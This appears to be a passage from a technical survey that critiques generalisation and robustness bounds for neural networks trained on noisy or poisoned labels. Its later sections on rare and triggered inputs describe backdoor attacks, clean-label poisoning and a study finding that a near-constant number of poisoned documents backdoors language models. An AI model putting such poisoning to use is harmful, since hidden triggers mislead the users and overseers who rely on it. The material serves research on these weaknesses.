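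For regression with the squared loss, Wainwright uses random signs to measure how closely a model has fitted the errors in its labels. The method takes the differences between the labels and the model's predictions, multiplies each by a random sign, rescales them, and adds them to the predictions to make artificial labels. It then retrains on these labels. The more closely the new model fits the artificial errors, the higher the bound on the original model's error. If the label errors have mean zero, the bound applies to the error measured against the clean function. With the label flips of the running example, it would apply to the error measured against a function that takes the values 0.6 and −0.6 in place of 1 and −1.

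Wainwright's guarantee covers only the training inputs, and the method needs a full retraining. In *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting*, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) retrain on several much smaller samples and extend the guarantee to new inputs. They assume the true function belongs to the model class and label errors are independent of the input, which rules out instance-dependent noise. *Perturbing the Derivative* (2025) extends refitting beyond the squared loss but leaves tests on real-world trained models to future work.

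Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) bound a model's risk without retraining it. They train a second, simpler model that has a tight bound, then measure how often the two models disagree on unlabelled data. If the simpler model is wrong on at most 8% of inputs and the two disagree on 5%, the original model is wrong on at most 13%, plus a sampling margin. Computing the 8% requires labelled data, so if those labels are noisy, the 13% is a bound on the noisy risk.

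## Checking whether the number means anything

A bound can be correctly proved and still be uninformative about a particular network. Two checks identify most such cases. The first is whether the bound is below the error of random guessing, which is 50% for two equally common classes and 99.9% for the thousand classes of ImageNet. The second is whether models with lower bounds also have lower test error.

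A bound can be non-vacuous and still rank models in the wrong order. Suppose it equals the noisy training error plus 0.25. In the running example, that gives 0.468 for the model that memorised nothing and 0.25 for the nearest-neighbour rule. Both bounds hold and are below 0.5, but the model that memorised nothing has the lower clean error, 0.03 compared with 0.218. Conversely, a bound equal to ten times the true error would rank models perfectly but would be vacuous for any model with an error above 0.1.

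### The NCSAM bound

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network by minimising the highest loss within a distance ρ of its current weights w. Xu, Deng and Pang (2026), in *NCSAM*, adapt SAM's guarantee to noisy labels. Let K be the number of weights and nₛ = (1 − α)n the number of correctly labelled examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, they state that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(w) ≤ (1/(1 − α)) · max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of R̃ₙ(w + ε) + 1/((1 − α)√nₛ) + √(X/(nₛ − 1)),

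where

X = (K/4)·ln(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(ln nₛ/K))²) + ¼ + ln(nₛ/δ) + 2 ln(6nₛ + 3K).

The factor 1/(1 − α) comes from counting only the untouched examples, as in the subset argument. It is 1.25 when 20% of labels are wrong and 2.5 when 60% are.

X comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average loss of a network after random noise is added to its weights. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of noisy weights is from a prior distribution fixed before training. Here the prior is centred on zero and every weight gets the same amount of noise, so X grows almost in proportion to K, even if many of the weights hardly affect the loss. The theorem extends the bound to the network without noise by assuming that adding the noise doesn't lower the clean loss on average.

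Most of the paper's experiments use ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. In the running example, nₛ is 40,000. If ‖w‖ is just 1.24 times ρ, X is about 2.56 million and the last term is √64 = 8, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Realistic values make the term larger. It is 27 when ‖w‖ = 10 and ρ = 0.05, a common radius for SAM, and reducing it to 1 would take about 29 million correctly labelled examples. With the original data and the same ratio of ‖w‖ to ρ, the whole bound would fall below 0.5 only if the network had fewer than about 700 weights.

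The bound fails the guessing test at every radius ρ. If ρ is smaller than ‖w‖, the last term is at least 6.9. If ρ is at least ‖w‖, the neighbourhood includes the network whose weights are all zero, which gives every input the same score. With two equally common classes, that network has an error of 50%, so the first term is at least 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

Xu and colleagues use the theorem to argue that label noise weakens SAM's guarantee by increasing the first term and reducing the effective sample size. But their argument compares two upper bounds that are both far above 1, so it doesn't show that the true error rises by a similar amount.

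### Is the clean subset a fair sample?

The theorem assumes that the correctly labelled examples follow the clean distribution. In the paper's noise model, example i has its own probability pᵢ of being mislabelled, drawn from a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. If pᵢ is drawn independently of the example's input and true label, then every example is equally likely to be labelled correctly, averaged over the draws, and the assumption holds. The input can still affect which wrong label a mislabelled example gets.

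The assumption fails if harder images have higher values of pᵢ, which is what people usually mean by instance-dependent noise. Xu and colleagues say that intermediate probabilities capture "ambiguous or hard samples". In the earlier example, a quarter of the photographs are blurred, and annotators mislabel 80% of those and no others. Blurred photographs therefore make up only 6% of the correctly labelled ones.

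Replacing the factor 1/(1 − α) with 1/(1 − p_max) would repair the first term, where p_max is an upper bound on any example's probability of being mislabelled. The clean risk is at most (1 − α)/(1 − p_max) times the expected loss on correctly labelled examples, and combining this with the subset argument gives the new factor. For the blurred photographs the factor is 5, and multiplying it by the noisy training error of 5% gives 25%, exactly the clean error. However, the repair requires knowing p_max and also increases the complexity term.

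### NCSAM's accuracy

The training method does much better than the bound. SAM uses the gradient of the loss to find the nearby weights with the highest loss, and wrong labels distort that gradient. To try to compensate, NCSAM selects examples on which the network's two highest scores are close, temporarily relabels them with the highest-scoring class other than their current label, and computes the gradient on these artificial errors. It adds a multiple of this gradient to SAM's perturbation and shrinks the result if it is longer than ρ. The multiple grows during the first half of training because early predictions are too unreliable to produce realistic labelling errors.

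The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Animals-10N is a set of animal photographs with real labelling errors.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 40% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric | CIFAR-10, 60% instance-dependent | CIFAR-100, 60% instance-dependent | Animals-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 79.7 | 67.2 | 51.7 | 38.1 | 82.0 |
| NCSAM | 92.7 | 89.0 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 84.3 |
| Best other method | 92.2 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 59.4 | 87.1 |

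NCSAM beat SAM in every column, but the gain was much smaller on real labelling errors. With 60% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, NCSAM was 24 points behind a method that identifies clean examples. Small differences in the table mean little because Xu and colleagues took most of the comparison figures from other papers, and SAM's figure for CIFAR-10 is higher with 80% symmetric noise (76.9%) than with 60%. Their text also gives slightly different results for NCSAM under 60% instance-dependent noise, 70.1% and 65.5%.

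These accuracy gains are evidence for the method but not for the theorem, which applies to any network, however it was trained, and does not involve the compensation. The theorem's first term uses the highest loss in the neighbourhood, and SAM's perturbation is the best first-order approximation to that maximum. NCSAM deliberately uses a different perturbation, so it is worse at minimising the quantity in the bound.

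### Ranking thousands of networks

Even a vacuous bound could be useful if it ranked models correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks on two image data sets, varying settings such as width, depth, learning rate and batch size. They computed over 40 measures for each network and checked how well each measure's ranking of the networks matched their ranking by generalisation gap. Since all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, ranking by gap was nearly the same as ranking by test error.

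Measures of how much the loss rises when the weights change did best. Many measures based on the size of the weights did badly, and one based on the product of spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with generalisation. Choosing the network with the lowest spectral-norm bound would often have been worse than choosing at random.

A good average correlation can hide serious failures, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, looked at each measure's worst case. They changed one training setting at a time and checked whether the measure moved in the same direction as the generalisation gap. Every measure did no better than chance in its worst setting. Both studies used clean labels. Noisy labels would make ranking harder, because most bounds include the training error on those labels, which falls when a model memorises them.

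### Can uniform convergence fail for trained networks?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that a bound can remain vacuous even if we shrink the class F to only the networks that training would find.

The main example is a linear classifier whose inputs contain a signal, which determines the label, and a very large number of random features. The classifier learns the signal but also fits the random features of each training example. Suppose the signal adds 1 to every margin and a training example's own random features add another 8, so training margins are about 9. The random features of a new input are almost unrelated to those in the training set, so they add almost nothing. The margin on a new input is therefore about 1, and the classifier is nearly always right.

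If we reverse the sign of the random features in every training example, the margins become 1 − 8 = −7, so the same classifier gets the whole reversed set wrong. The reversed set is exactly as likely as the original because the random features are symmetric around zero. A uniform bound has to cover every pairing of a typical data set with a classifier that training might return, including this one, which has an error of 100% on the sample and almost 0% on new data. The bound must therefore allow a gap of nearly 1, even if F contains only classifiers with a low true error.

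The term 2λℜₙ(F) in the three-term bound still has to be at least about 1, even though the error on the sample is higher than the true error, because Rademacher complexity limits the gap between them in both directions. An upper bound on R(f) only has to limit R(f) − Rₙ(f), which is small here, but we would need another argument to prove that it is small. Assuming that every classifier in F has a low true error would assume the conclusion.

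Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2020) give a better reply in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*. They apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate and separately bound the difference between the surrogate and the trained classifier. In the linear example, the surrogate could ignore the random features. It would then be the same classifier for every training set, with a complexity of zero, and would agree with the trained classifier on nearly all new inputs. Such a surrogate is hard to find for a real network, where nobody knows which features are signal.

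The linear example also doesn't prove that uniform convergence fails on every real data set. But Nagarajan and Kolter found that several norm-based bounds grew as they added MNIST training data, while the test error fell. Bounds from a holdout or from random labels, as in RATT, avoid the problem because they measure the trained model directly.

### Curvature bounds for fine-tuned networks

The NCSAM bound is so large because it counts every weight. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, Ju, Li and Zhang (2022) count only weight changes in directions where the loss is curved. They study fine-tuned networks and centre the PAC-Bayes prior on the pretrained weights instead of on zero.

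Suppose fine-tuning has moved the weights by v in a single direction, where the loss has curvature h. Adding noise of variance s² raises the loss by roughly hs², and the PAC-Bayes penalty is roughly v²/(ns²). Choosing s² to minimise the sum gives a total of 2|v|√(h/n). If the loss is flat in that direction, h is zero and so is the total, however far the weights have moved.

For a whole network, the curvature is given by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. With probability at least 0.99,

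expected loss ≤ (1 + ε)·[training loss + √C · Σᵢ √𝓗ᵢ / √n] + ξ,

where C is the largest possible loss, ε is a small constant, and 𝓗ᵢ is the largest value over the data of vᵢᵀHᵢ⁺vᵢ. The vector vᵢ is the change in layer i's weights, and Hᵢ⁺ is that layer's Hessian with its negative curvature removed. The remainder ξ is of order n^(−3/4).

A second theorem covers models trained on corrupted labels with a corrected loss like that of Natarajan and colleagues. It assumes class-conditional noise with known flip rates. For two classes with symmetric flips at rate ρ, the complexity term grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − 2ρ), leaving aside a switch to a cruder measure of curvature. Van Rooyen and Williamson's lower bound contains the same factor.

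The published values, however, come from the theorem without noise correction. They are 2.26 on CIFAR-10, 7.23 on CIFAR-100, and 3.83 and 9.71 on the text-classification tasks MRPC and SST-2. The CIFAR-10 value is far smaller than earlier bounds, which ranged from 10⁶ to 10⁶⁹. But all four values are vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1, because they exceed 1. If the loss is cross-entropy, uniform guessing gives 2.30, 4.61, 0.69 and 0.69, so only the CIFAR-10 value is lower, and the training loss still has to be added to it.

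Even these values are not full guarantees. Ju and colleagues calculate 𝓗ᵢ as a maximum over the training and test data, which may miss higher values elsewhere. The constant in ξ includes the cube of the product of the layer widths, which for ten layers of width 100 is a factor of more than 10⁶⁰, far too large for n^(−3/4) to offset. The theorem also requires a twice-differentiable activation, but the ResNet-50 used for the CIFAR values has ReLUs.

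The curvature measure does better on the ranking test. It followed the generalisation gap closely across seven fine-tuning methods, though in a much smaller comparison than those of Jiang and Dziugaite. The training method based on the theorem combines the corrected loss with a limit on how far each layer can move. On a collection of sketches with 40% of labels flipped at random, it reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for the best alternative. On clip-art images labelled by imperfect rules, it reached 83.3%, compared with 82.8% for the distance limit alone and 78.0% for the corrected loss alone, so most of the benefit there came from the distance limit.

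### Local-robustness bounds on ImageNet

Local-robustness bounds divide the inputs into regions and ask how much the loss varies within each one. Older versions used the largest variation in any region. For the 0–1 loss this is 1 as soon as one region contains both a right and a wrong prediction, so the bound is vacuous for almost any imperfect classifier. Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, use averages instead. Their tightest bound is

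R(f) ≤ Σᵢ (nᵢ/n)·aᵢ(f) + g,

where nᵢ is the number of training examples in region i, aᵢ(f) is the model's true error in that region, and g allows for the difference between the observed and true frequencies of the regions. Another version adds the average variation of the loss within each region to the training error.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) proposes a bound that needs only training data. The table compares the results for four ImageNet models, in percentages.

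| Model | Training error | Test error | Average variation | Average regional error | Training data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 18.5 | 30.1 | 87.9 | 62.5 | 55.1 |
| ResNet50 V1 | 13.1 | 23.9 | 74.3 | 54.6 | 49.8 |
| ResNet152 V2 | 5.2 | 17.7 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 41.8 |
| Swin Transformer B V2 | 6.4 | 15.9 | 55.1 | 44.4 | 43.0 |

All of these values pass the guessing test. Across 20 models, the bound from average regional error also had a correlation of −0.993 with test accuracy. The regional errors are unknown, so Than and colleagues estimate them from the 50,000 labelled images in the ImageNet validation set. This makes the bound roughly the validation error plus 30 points, so the correlation is less impressive than it looks. An ordinary holdout bound on the same images would add only 0.7 points at δ = 0.01. With 10,000 regions, there are only about five validation images per region,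 and the bound does not allow for the resulting sampling error.

The theory assumes clean, independent training data. The regional-error bound would still hold under label noise if the regions depended only on the inputs, because the training labels do not affect nᵢ, but it would need correctly labelled validation data. The version that includes the training error would bound the noisy risk rather than the clean risk.

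The bound of Than and Phan fails the ranking test. With their simplest way of choosing regions, it equals the training error plus 36.65 points for all 30 models they tested, so it ranks models by training error alone. The lowest value, 40.1%, belongs to a vision transformer with a test error of 20.3%. The most accurate model, with a test error of 11.8%, has a bound of 42.2%. Better-chosen regions reduce the added constant to about 26.5 points, but it is still the same for every model. (Nine rows of the published results for the other two choices of regions appear to be out of order, which hides this pattern.)

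A more basic problem is that the theorem also cannot hold as stated. It explicitly allows the model to depend on the training set, so it covers a model that stores the training set, gives the right label to every stored image and a wrong label to every other image. This model's training error is zero, so the bound limits its true error to 36.65%, but its true error is close to 100%. The proof sketch fixes a model and then treats the training examples as fresh draws, which is not valid for a model trained on them.

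*Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Deep Learning Models* (Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues, 2026) weights the robustness term by the numbers of stable and unstable examples in each region. It reports bounds for ImageNet models that are non-vacuous and tighter than those of earlier methods. Its stated aim is to evaluate models on ordinary data, not to account for corrupted labels.

### Randomly chosen networks that fit corrupted labels

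*Deep lifts* covers corrupted training labels, but it replaces training with a random choice of weights. Madhow and Wang choose the weights of a network of width W and depth D uniformly at random from all the settings that fit every training label to within a small tolerance. They ask how often such a network is wrong on new inputs.

Suppose first that the labels are clean and a small network of width w can compute the true function. The large network can copy it by giving its extra neurons negative biases, so that they output zero. Their outgoing weights can then take any value. Only about wWD of the roughly W²D weights have to be set carefully, so a large share of all possible settings computes nearly the right function.

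A given network with an error of t on new inputs fits all n training labels with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is below exp(−tn). Once tn exceeds about wWD·ln q, where q measures how precisely the careful weights must be set, most settings that fit the training data also generalise well, and they greatly outnumber those that don't. A random choice among the settings that fit therefore has an error at most of order (wWD·ln q)/n.

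With m corrupted labels, the small network no longer fits the training set. The proof adds narrow bumps to the network, each of which changes the output at one corrupted example and almost nowhere else. This raises the limit on the error, measured against the true function, to order W(wD + m)·ln q/n.

If a constant share of the labels is wrong, m/n does not shrink with more data, and the bound is roughly proportional to that share. This resembles tempered overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels and its error neither vanishes nor rises to the level of guessing, as with the nearest-neighbour rule in the running example. But the theorem gives only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the error settles between those two levels. The result also applies at a particular sample size, with a depth proportional to n, and the guarantee eventually worsens as n grows.

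The theorem fails both tests on the running example. With 20% of labels wrong and a width of 100, W·m/n is 20. Even if ln q and the unspecified constant were both 1, the bound would be vacuous for any width of five or more. The bound also depends on the architecture and the data but not on the particular weights, so it is the same for every network of a given size that fits the training set. Gradient descent does not choose uniformly among those networks, so the guarantee does not carry over to a network trained by gradient descent.

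## What the bound says about robustness in practice

In papers on corrupted data, "robust" may mean that a model tolerates wrong training labels, withstands small changes to its test inputs, works on a different test distribution, or behaves well on rare or deliberately altered inputs. A model can be robust in one of these senses without being robust in the others. The three-term bound limits the average loss on the clean distribution, so it supports some of these claims better than others.

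| Claim | What the three-term bound gives |
|---|---|
| Tolerates wrong training labels | A limit on the average clean error |
| Withstands small changes to test inputs | The same limit plus λL times the size of the change |
| Works on a different test distribution | No limit |
| Behaves well on rare or triggered inputs | No useful limit |

### Wrong training labels

The bound holds for any pattern of wrong labels, but it limits only the average error. A group that makes up a share q of all inputs adds q times its own error to the clean risk, so its error can be as high as R(f)/q. In the running example, the model could have a 3% clean error because it gets every input wrong in a group that makes up 3% of all inputs.

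A wrong label can raise the bound much more than a slightly damaged input can, and experiments on language models show a similar difference. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports results for three models with 20% to 40% of their training examples corrupted. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the two-class task of deciding whether a review is positive.

| Training data | GPT-2 | Qwen2-0.5B | Llama-2-7B |
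|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.3 | 94.4 | 94.1 |
| 20% of labels flipped | 90.7 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| 30% of labels flipped | 88.8 | 81.6 | 95.1 |
| 40% of labels flipped | 75.5 | 57.7 | 85.1 |
| Typing errors in 40% of reviews | 90.9 | 94.2 | 94.1 |
| Grammatical errors in 40% of reviews | 91.4 | 94.3 | 93.8 |

Although a learner with unlimited data could ignore label flips even at a rate of 40%, Qwen2's accuracy fell most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing. Llama-2 did better with 30% of labels flipped than with clean labels, so the smaller differences in the table may only reflect variation between runs. All three models are also small or old by 2026 standards.

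In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) deleted, shuffled, replaced and misspelled words in instructions but left the answers intact. After training with every instruction damaged, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.0 on MMLU, compared with 65.8 after training on the original instructions. When the test instructions were also damaged, the scores were 61.2 and 60.7, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

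### Perturbed test inputs

Suppose sensor noise or an attacker moves each test input by up to r. The loss at the worst perturbed version exceeds the loss at the clean input by at most λLr. Averaging over inputs gives

risk under perturbation ≤ R(f) + λLr,

where R(f) is the clean risk under the ramp loss.

For the linear model from earlier sections, λ = 1 and L = 5. With a clean risk of 0.03, the bound is 0.08 at r = 0.01, 0.28 at r = 0.05 and 0.53 at r = 0.1. The inputs have length up to 10, so a change of only 1% of that maximum makes the bound worse than a coin toss. The bound is even harder to keep small for photographs. Attack experiments on CIFAR-10 often let every pixel value change by up to 8/255 of its range, which over 3,072 values can add up to a distance of 1.74. Keeping λLr below 0.1 would then require λL to be below 0.06.

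The margins give a sharper limit: the error under perturbation is at most the share of clean inputs with margins of at most Lr, because a perturbation can cause an error only at those inputs. If every score in the linear example is at least 1 from zero, the error stays at 3% for any r below 0.2. For larger r, the limit depends on how many inputs have margins above Lr. Correctly labelled held-out examples are enough to estimate this share, but the calculation still needs a proven upper bound on L.

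*Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations* (Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues, 2024) avoids L by treating a change of input as a change of weights. If a neuron has a weight of 2, raising its input from 0.5 to 0.6 has the same effect as raising the weight to 2.4. The paper's theorem bounds the training loss on corrupted inputs by the loss with suitably rescaled weights, plus a multiple of the squared weight norm. It requires corruption of limited size and a loss whose input gradient is Lipschitz. The right rescaling isn't known for an unknown corruption, so the training method uses random ones, on the assumption that robustness to these carries over. The theorem therefore motivates the method but does not guarantee that the trained network is robust.

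### Memorised labels and adversarial error

Adversarial error is the share of inputs for which an attacker can find a misclassified point within a given distance. Fitting wrong labels can increase it even when the clean error stays low. The law of robustness links such fits to a larger Lipschitz constant, which suggests this effect. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) proves it directly for data that form tight clusters.

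Suppose the running example's inputs form 1,000 equally common clusters, each with a single true class. Each training example has probability 0.2/1,000 of being a mislabelled member of a given cluster. The chance that 50,000 examples include no mislabelled member of that cluster is about e⁻¹⁰, so with probability at least 95% every cluster contains a wrong label. A network that interpolates makes a mistake at every mislabelled point. An attacker who can move an input anywhere within its cluster can therefore always cause an error. The clean error may still be almost zero, because the network could be wrong only at the mislabelled points.

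In experiments on MNIST, fitting random labels raised adversarial error sharply, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. Sanyal and colleagues also built a simpler task by adding random noise to one image of a 0 and one of a 1. For some noise levels, test error stayed close to zero while adversarial error rose considerably. In the network's learned feature space, the successful attacks lay close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class.

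The assumption about clusters is strong. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) prove that even without it, any classifier that fits noisy labels has an adversarial error of at least 25%, given enough data. The amount of data depends on the number of small balls needed to cover all possible inputs. For MNIST, with each pixel allowed to change by 0.2, they estimate that the theorem needs more than 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, although the effect already appears with 50,000. They also construct a distribution on which a classifier can fit exponentially many noisy labels and remain robust. The vulnerability of real networks must therefore depend partly on the data or on how networks fit isolated labels.

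Adversarial robustness also depends on which images are mislabelled. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit a version of CIFAR-10 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 9% of the images. These networks were almost as robust as ones trained on clean labels, whereas uniform noise at the same rate did more damage. Human annotators tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours that an attacker could move towards them. Uniform noise can therefore harm robustness more than human mistakes do, even though it is the mildest kind of noise for clean accuracy.

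### Label noise from adversarial training

Adversarial training perturbs each training input to raise the loss as much as possible, then trains on the perturbed input with its original label. This makes wrong labels harder to fit. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's training images, or about 9,000. Ordinary training fitted every label. Adversarial training left 997 examples unfitted, 994 of which had random labels, but it still fitted nearly nine in ten of the randomly labelled images.

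Adversarial training can leave rare but correctly labelled examples unfitted. When Sanyal and colleagues increased the perturbation radius from 0 to 0.25 and then 1, a ResNet-50's accuracy on unperturbed test images fell from 95.3% to 92.8% and then 81.6%.

Adversarial training also creates label noise of its own. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, point out that a perturbed image keeps its old label even if the perturbation has made its content ambiguous. Suppose a set of perturbed photographs each have a 90% probability of showing a dog and a 10% probability of showing a cat. Labelling them all "dog" makes about 10% of the labels wrong. For perturbations of size ε computed from the true label probabilities, Dong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

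share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)·h/K − (ε²/4)·H − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here q is the average probability that the given label is correct for the unperturbed input. K is the local Lipschitz constant of that label probability with respect to the input, and h and H are the label probability's smallest and largest curvatures nearby. For small ε, the first term dominates the second, so the guaranteed noise grows with the perturbation. If every original label is certain, q is 1 and the formula does not guarantee any noise.

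Adversarial training perturbs images but keeps their old labels, and the resulting label noise may explain robust overfitting, in which the test error under attack starts to rise partway through training. Dong and colleagues reproduced a similar rise by training normally on a fixed set of adversarially perturbed images with their old labels. Random Gaussian perturbations did not cause the rise, even at a much larger radius. In the three-term bound, this label noise falls under λLΔ, because α includes only labels that are wrong for the unperturbed input.

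### Shifted test distributions

A limit on R(f) applies to another distribution only if we know how the two distributions are related. If no input is more than w times as common in the new distribution as in the old one, the new risk is at most w·R(f). Suppose all the running example's errors are on blurred photographs, which make up 6% of the data. If a faulty camera raises that share to 60%, w is 10 and the error rate rises from 3% to 30%. If the new distribution contains inputs that could not occur in the old one, w is infinite.

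People often rely instead on the observation that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually do better on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that memorised label noise can reverse this relationship. They fine-tuned more than 400 networks on satellite images in which object type was artificially correlated with region, and tested them on images without that correlation. With clean labels, accuracy on familiar and shifted data rose together. They then corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, those with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on shifted data. The relationship stayed positive, though weaker, among networks that did not fully fit the noise.

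A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose an input has a score of 1, and the classifier uses 100 irrelevant features, each with a weight of size 0.1, to fit wrong labels. A shift that moves these features by an average of 0.2 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2, which reverses the prediction. With only 25 such features, the score would fall by 0.5 and the prediction would stay the same. If the individual shifts are independent and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, the theorem of Sanyal and colleagues guarantees an error with probability at least 86% for 100 features.

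The theorem applies only when the average shift opposes the classifier's weights. Where it applies, more data may not help. In simulations with noisy labels, larger training sets improved accuracy on the original distribution but reduced it on the shifted one, because the classifier used more irrelevant features. Choosing a model with a validation set from the original distribution would then favour the one that is less accurate after the shift, even if all the validation labels were correct.

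### Rare and triggered inputs

A low clean risk is weak evidence about inputs that rarely occur. The earlier test on 1,000 expert-checked labels limited the running example's clean risk to 0.069, but the model could still be wrong on every input in a group that makes up 6.9% of the distribution. A model with a backdoor has been trained to give an attacker's chosen response when the attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to an input. If triggered inputs never occur in the clean distribution, even a clean risk of zero does not limit the model's error on them.

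Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, therefore prove separate bounds for clean and triggered inputs. In their setting, the attacker alters the inputs of a share α of the training examples in one class and leaves all the labels correct. For networks of fixed width and depth, with high probability,

clean error ≤ ((4 − 2α)/(1 − α)) · error on the poisoned training set + O(1/√n).

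The factor is 4 even without poisoning, and rises to 4.2 at α = 10% and 6 at α = 50%. It makes no difference for a network that interpolates, so the whole bound comes from the last term. For two classes, a width of 100 and a depth of 10, that term is about 6 at n = 50,000, even if the hidden constant is 1 and α is zero, so the bound is vacuous.

The bound for triggered inputs requires extra conditions on the trigger and the network. It limits how often the attack fails, so it is a guarantee for the attacker. This bound and the bound for clean data can both be small, in which case the model is accurate on clean data and almost always gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present.

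A model can be backdoored even when α, the poisoned fraction of its training data, is small. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough to create a backdoor at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Less than 0.001% of the largest models' training text was poisoned, so α would add less than 0.00001 to the three-term bound. Adding more clean data would reduce this amount further, even where the backdoor still worked.

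The main experiments used a backdoor that made models produce gibberish, so they do not show that the same number of documents would be enough to cause more complex behaviour. Souly and colleagues found a similar dependence on the number of poisoned examples during fine-tuning. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

Screening does not necessarily remove the danger. If every poisoned example passed a safety screen, estimating α by counting rejected examples would give zero, but the poisoned examples could still change the model's behaviour.

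### Holistic robust training

Stronger guarantees need explicit limits on what an attacker can change. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) handles poisoned training data, perturbed test inputs and sampling error together. Its method, holistic robust training, minimises the highest expected loss over a set of possible test distributions. The set allows a share α of the training examples to change arbitrarily and the others to move within a chosen range. To account for sampling error, it also allows the resulting distribution to differ from the test distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most t.

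With the 0–1 loss, no input perturbations and t = 0, the worst-case loss in the running example is again 0.418, the noisy-label term. At t = 0.1, one of the values Bennouna and colleagues tested, the worst-case loss rises to 0.64.

The certificate assumes that the examples were independent before poisoning, that the poisoned share is below α, and that test perturbations stay strictly inside the chosen range. The worst-case loss is then at least the test loss for every network at once, with probability at least 1 − exp(−tn + O(1)). The constant does not depend on the number of weights, but it does depend on the size of the input space, which is vast for photographs. With t = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the certificate is informative only if the constant is below 5,000. In practice, training searches for the worst perturbation with a limited number of gradient steps and may miss it, so the computed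 loss can be lower than the theorem's.

On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, holistic robust training had 49.6% error under attack at the end of training, compared with 53.9% for ordinary adversarial training, and took less than 6% longer. Adversarial training with early stopping did better, at 46.9%, so the main benefit of holistic robust training was that it depended less on choosing when to stop.

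### Certificates against poisoning

Other methods certify that no permitted change to the training data could alter a particular prediction. Deep partition aggregation (DPA) divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and takes a vote, so a wrong label can affect only one model. If 1,800 of 3,000 models vote for one class and 1,200 for the other, an attacker must change 300 votes to force a tie, so the prediction is safe against any 299 wrong labels. The drawback is that each model has little training data, since dividing MNIST's 60,000 training images among 3,000 models leaves 20 for each.

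*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies a single model and usually leaves its training algorithm unchanged. For each weight, the method tracks an interval containing every value the weight could reach under a permitted attack. At each training step, it bounds every example's gradient and assumes the attacker chooses the most damaging examples. For instance, if all the gradients for one weight lie between −1 and 1, and the attacker controls 5 of the 100 examples in a batch, the average gradient can change by at most 0.1. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, training must also clip the gradients to keep the intervals finite.

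The intervals are too wide because the calculation uses the worst examples for each weight separately, while a real attacker has to use the same examples for all of them. The excess width accumulates over layers and training steps, so useful certificates tend to require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual. They are also weaker for problems with many classes. The limit on poisoned examples applies to each batch, not to the whole data set. Training typically takes less than twice as long as normal when the intervals are computed.

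On MNIST, DPA certified higher accuracy than this method at every attack size, but it needed 3,000 models. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the final part of a small network on retinal scans, using batches of 6,000. With about 600 potentially wrong labels per batch, the certified accuracy fell to the network's level before fine-tuning. Certification against triggers was much weaker. Allowing each test pixel to change by 0.009 reduced certified accuracy below 50%, even with no poisoned training data. For a model that predicts steering angles from road images, the certified error grew as they allowed more poisoned labels.

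These certificates show that a prediction is stable, but it can still be wrong, so calculating certified accuracy requires correctly labelled test data.

### Limiting what training can learn from the data

In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) adjust a trained language model without using gradients. Their algorithm proposes changes to the model, compares versions on the whole data set and keeps only the result of each comparison. After b two-way comparisons, there are at most 2ᵇ possible final models, however many weights the algorithm changes. With 50,000 independent examples and up to 355 comparisons, a union bound over these models keeps the gap between training and true error below 0.05 with 95% probability.

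They also bound the effect of poisoning when each comparison is a majority vote over n independent preferences. If an attacker can alter m preferences in each comparison, the stated probability that the final model changes is at most

b(2m + 1)/√(2πn).

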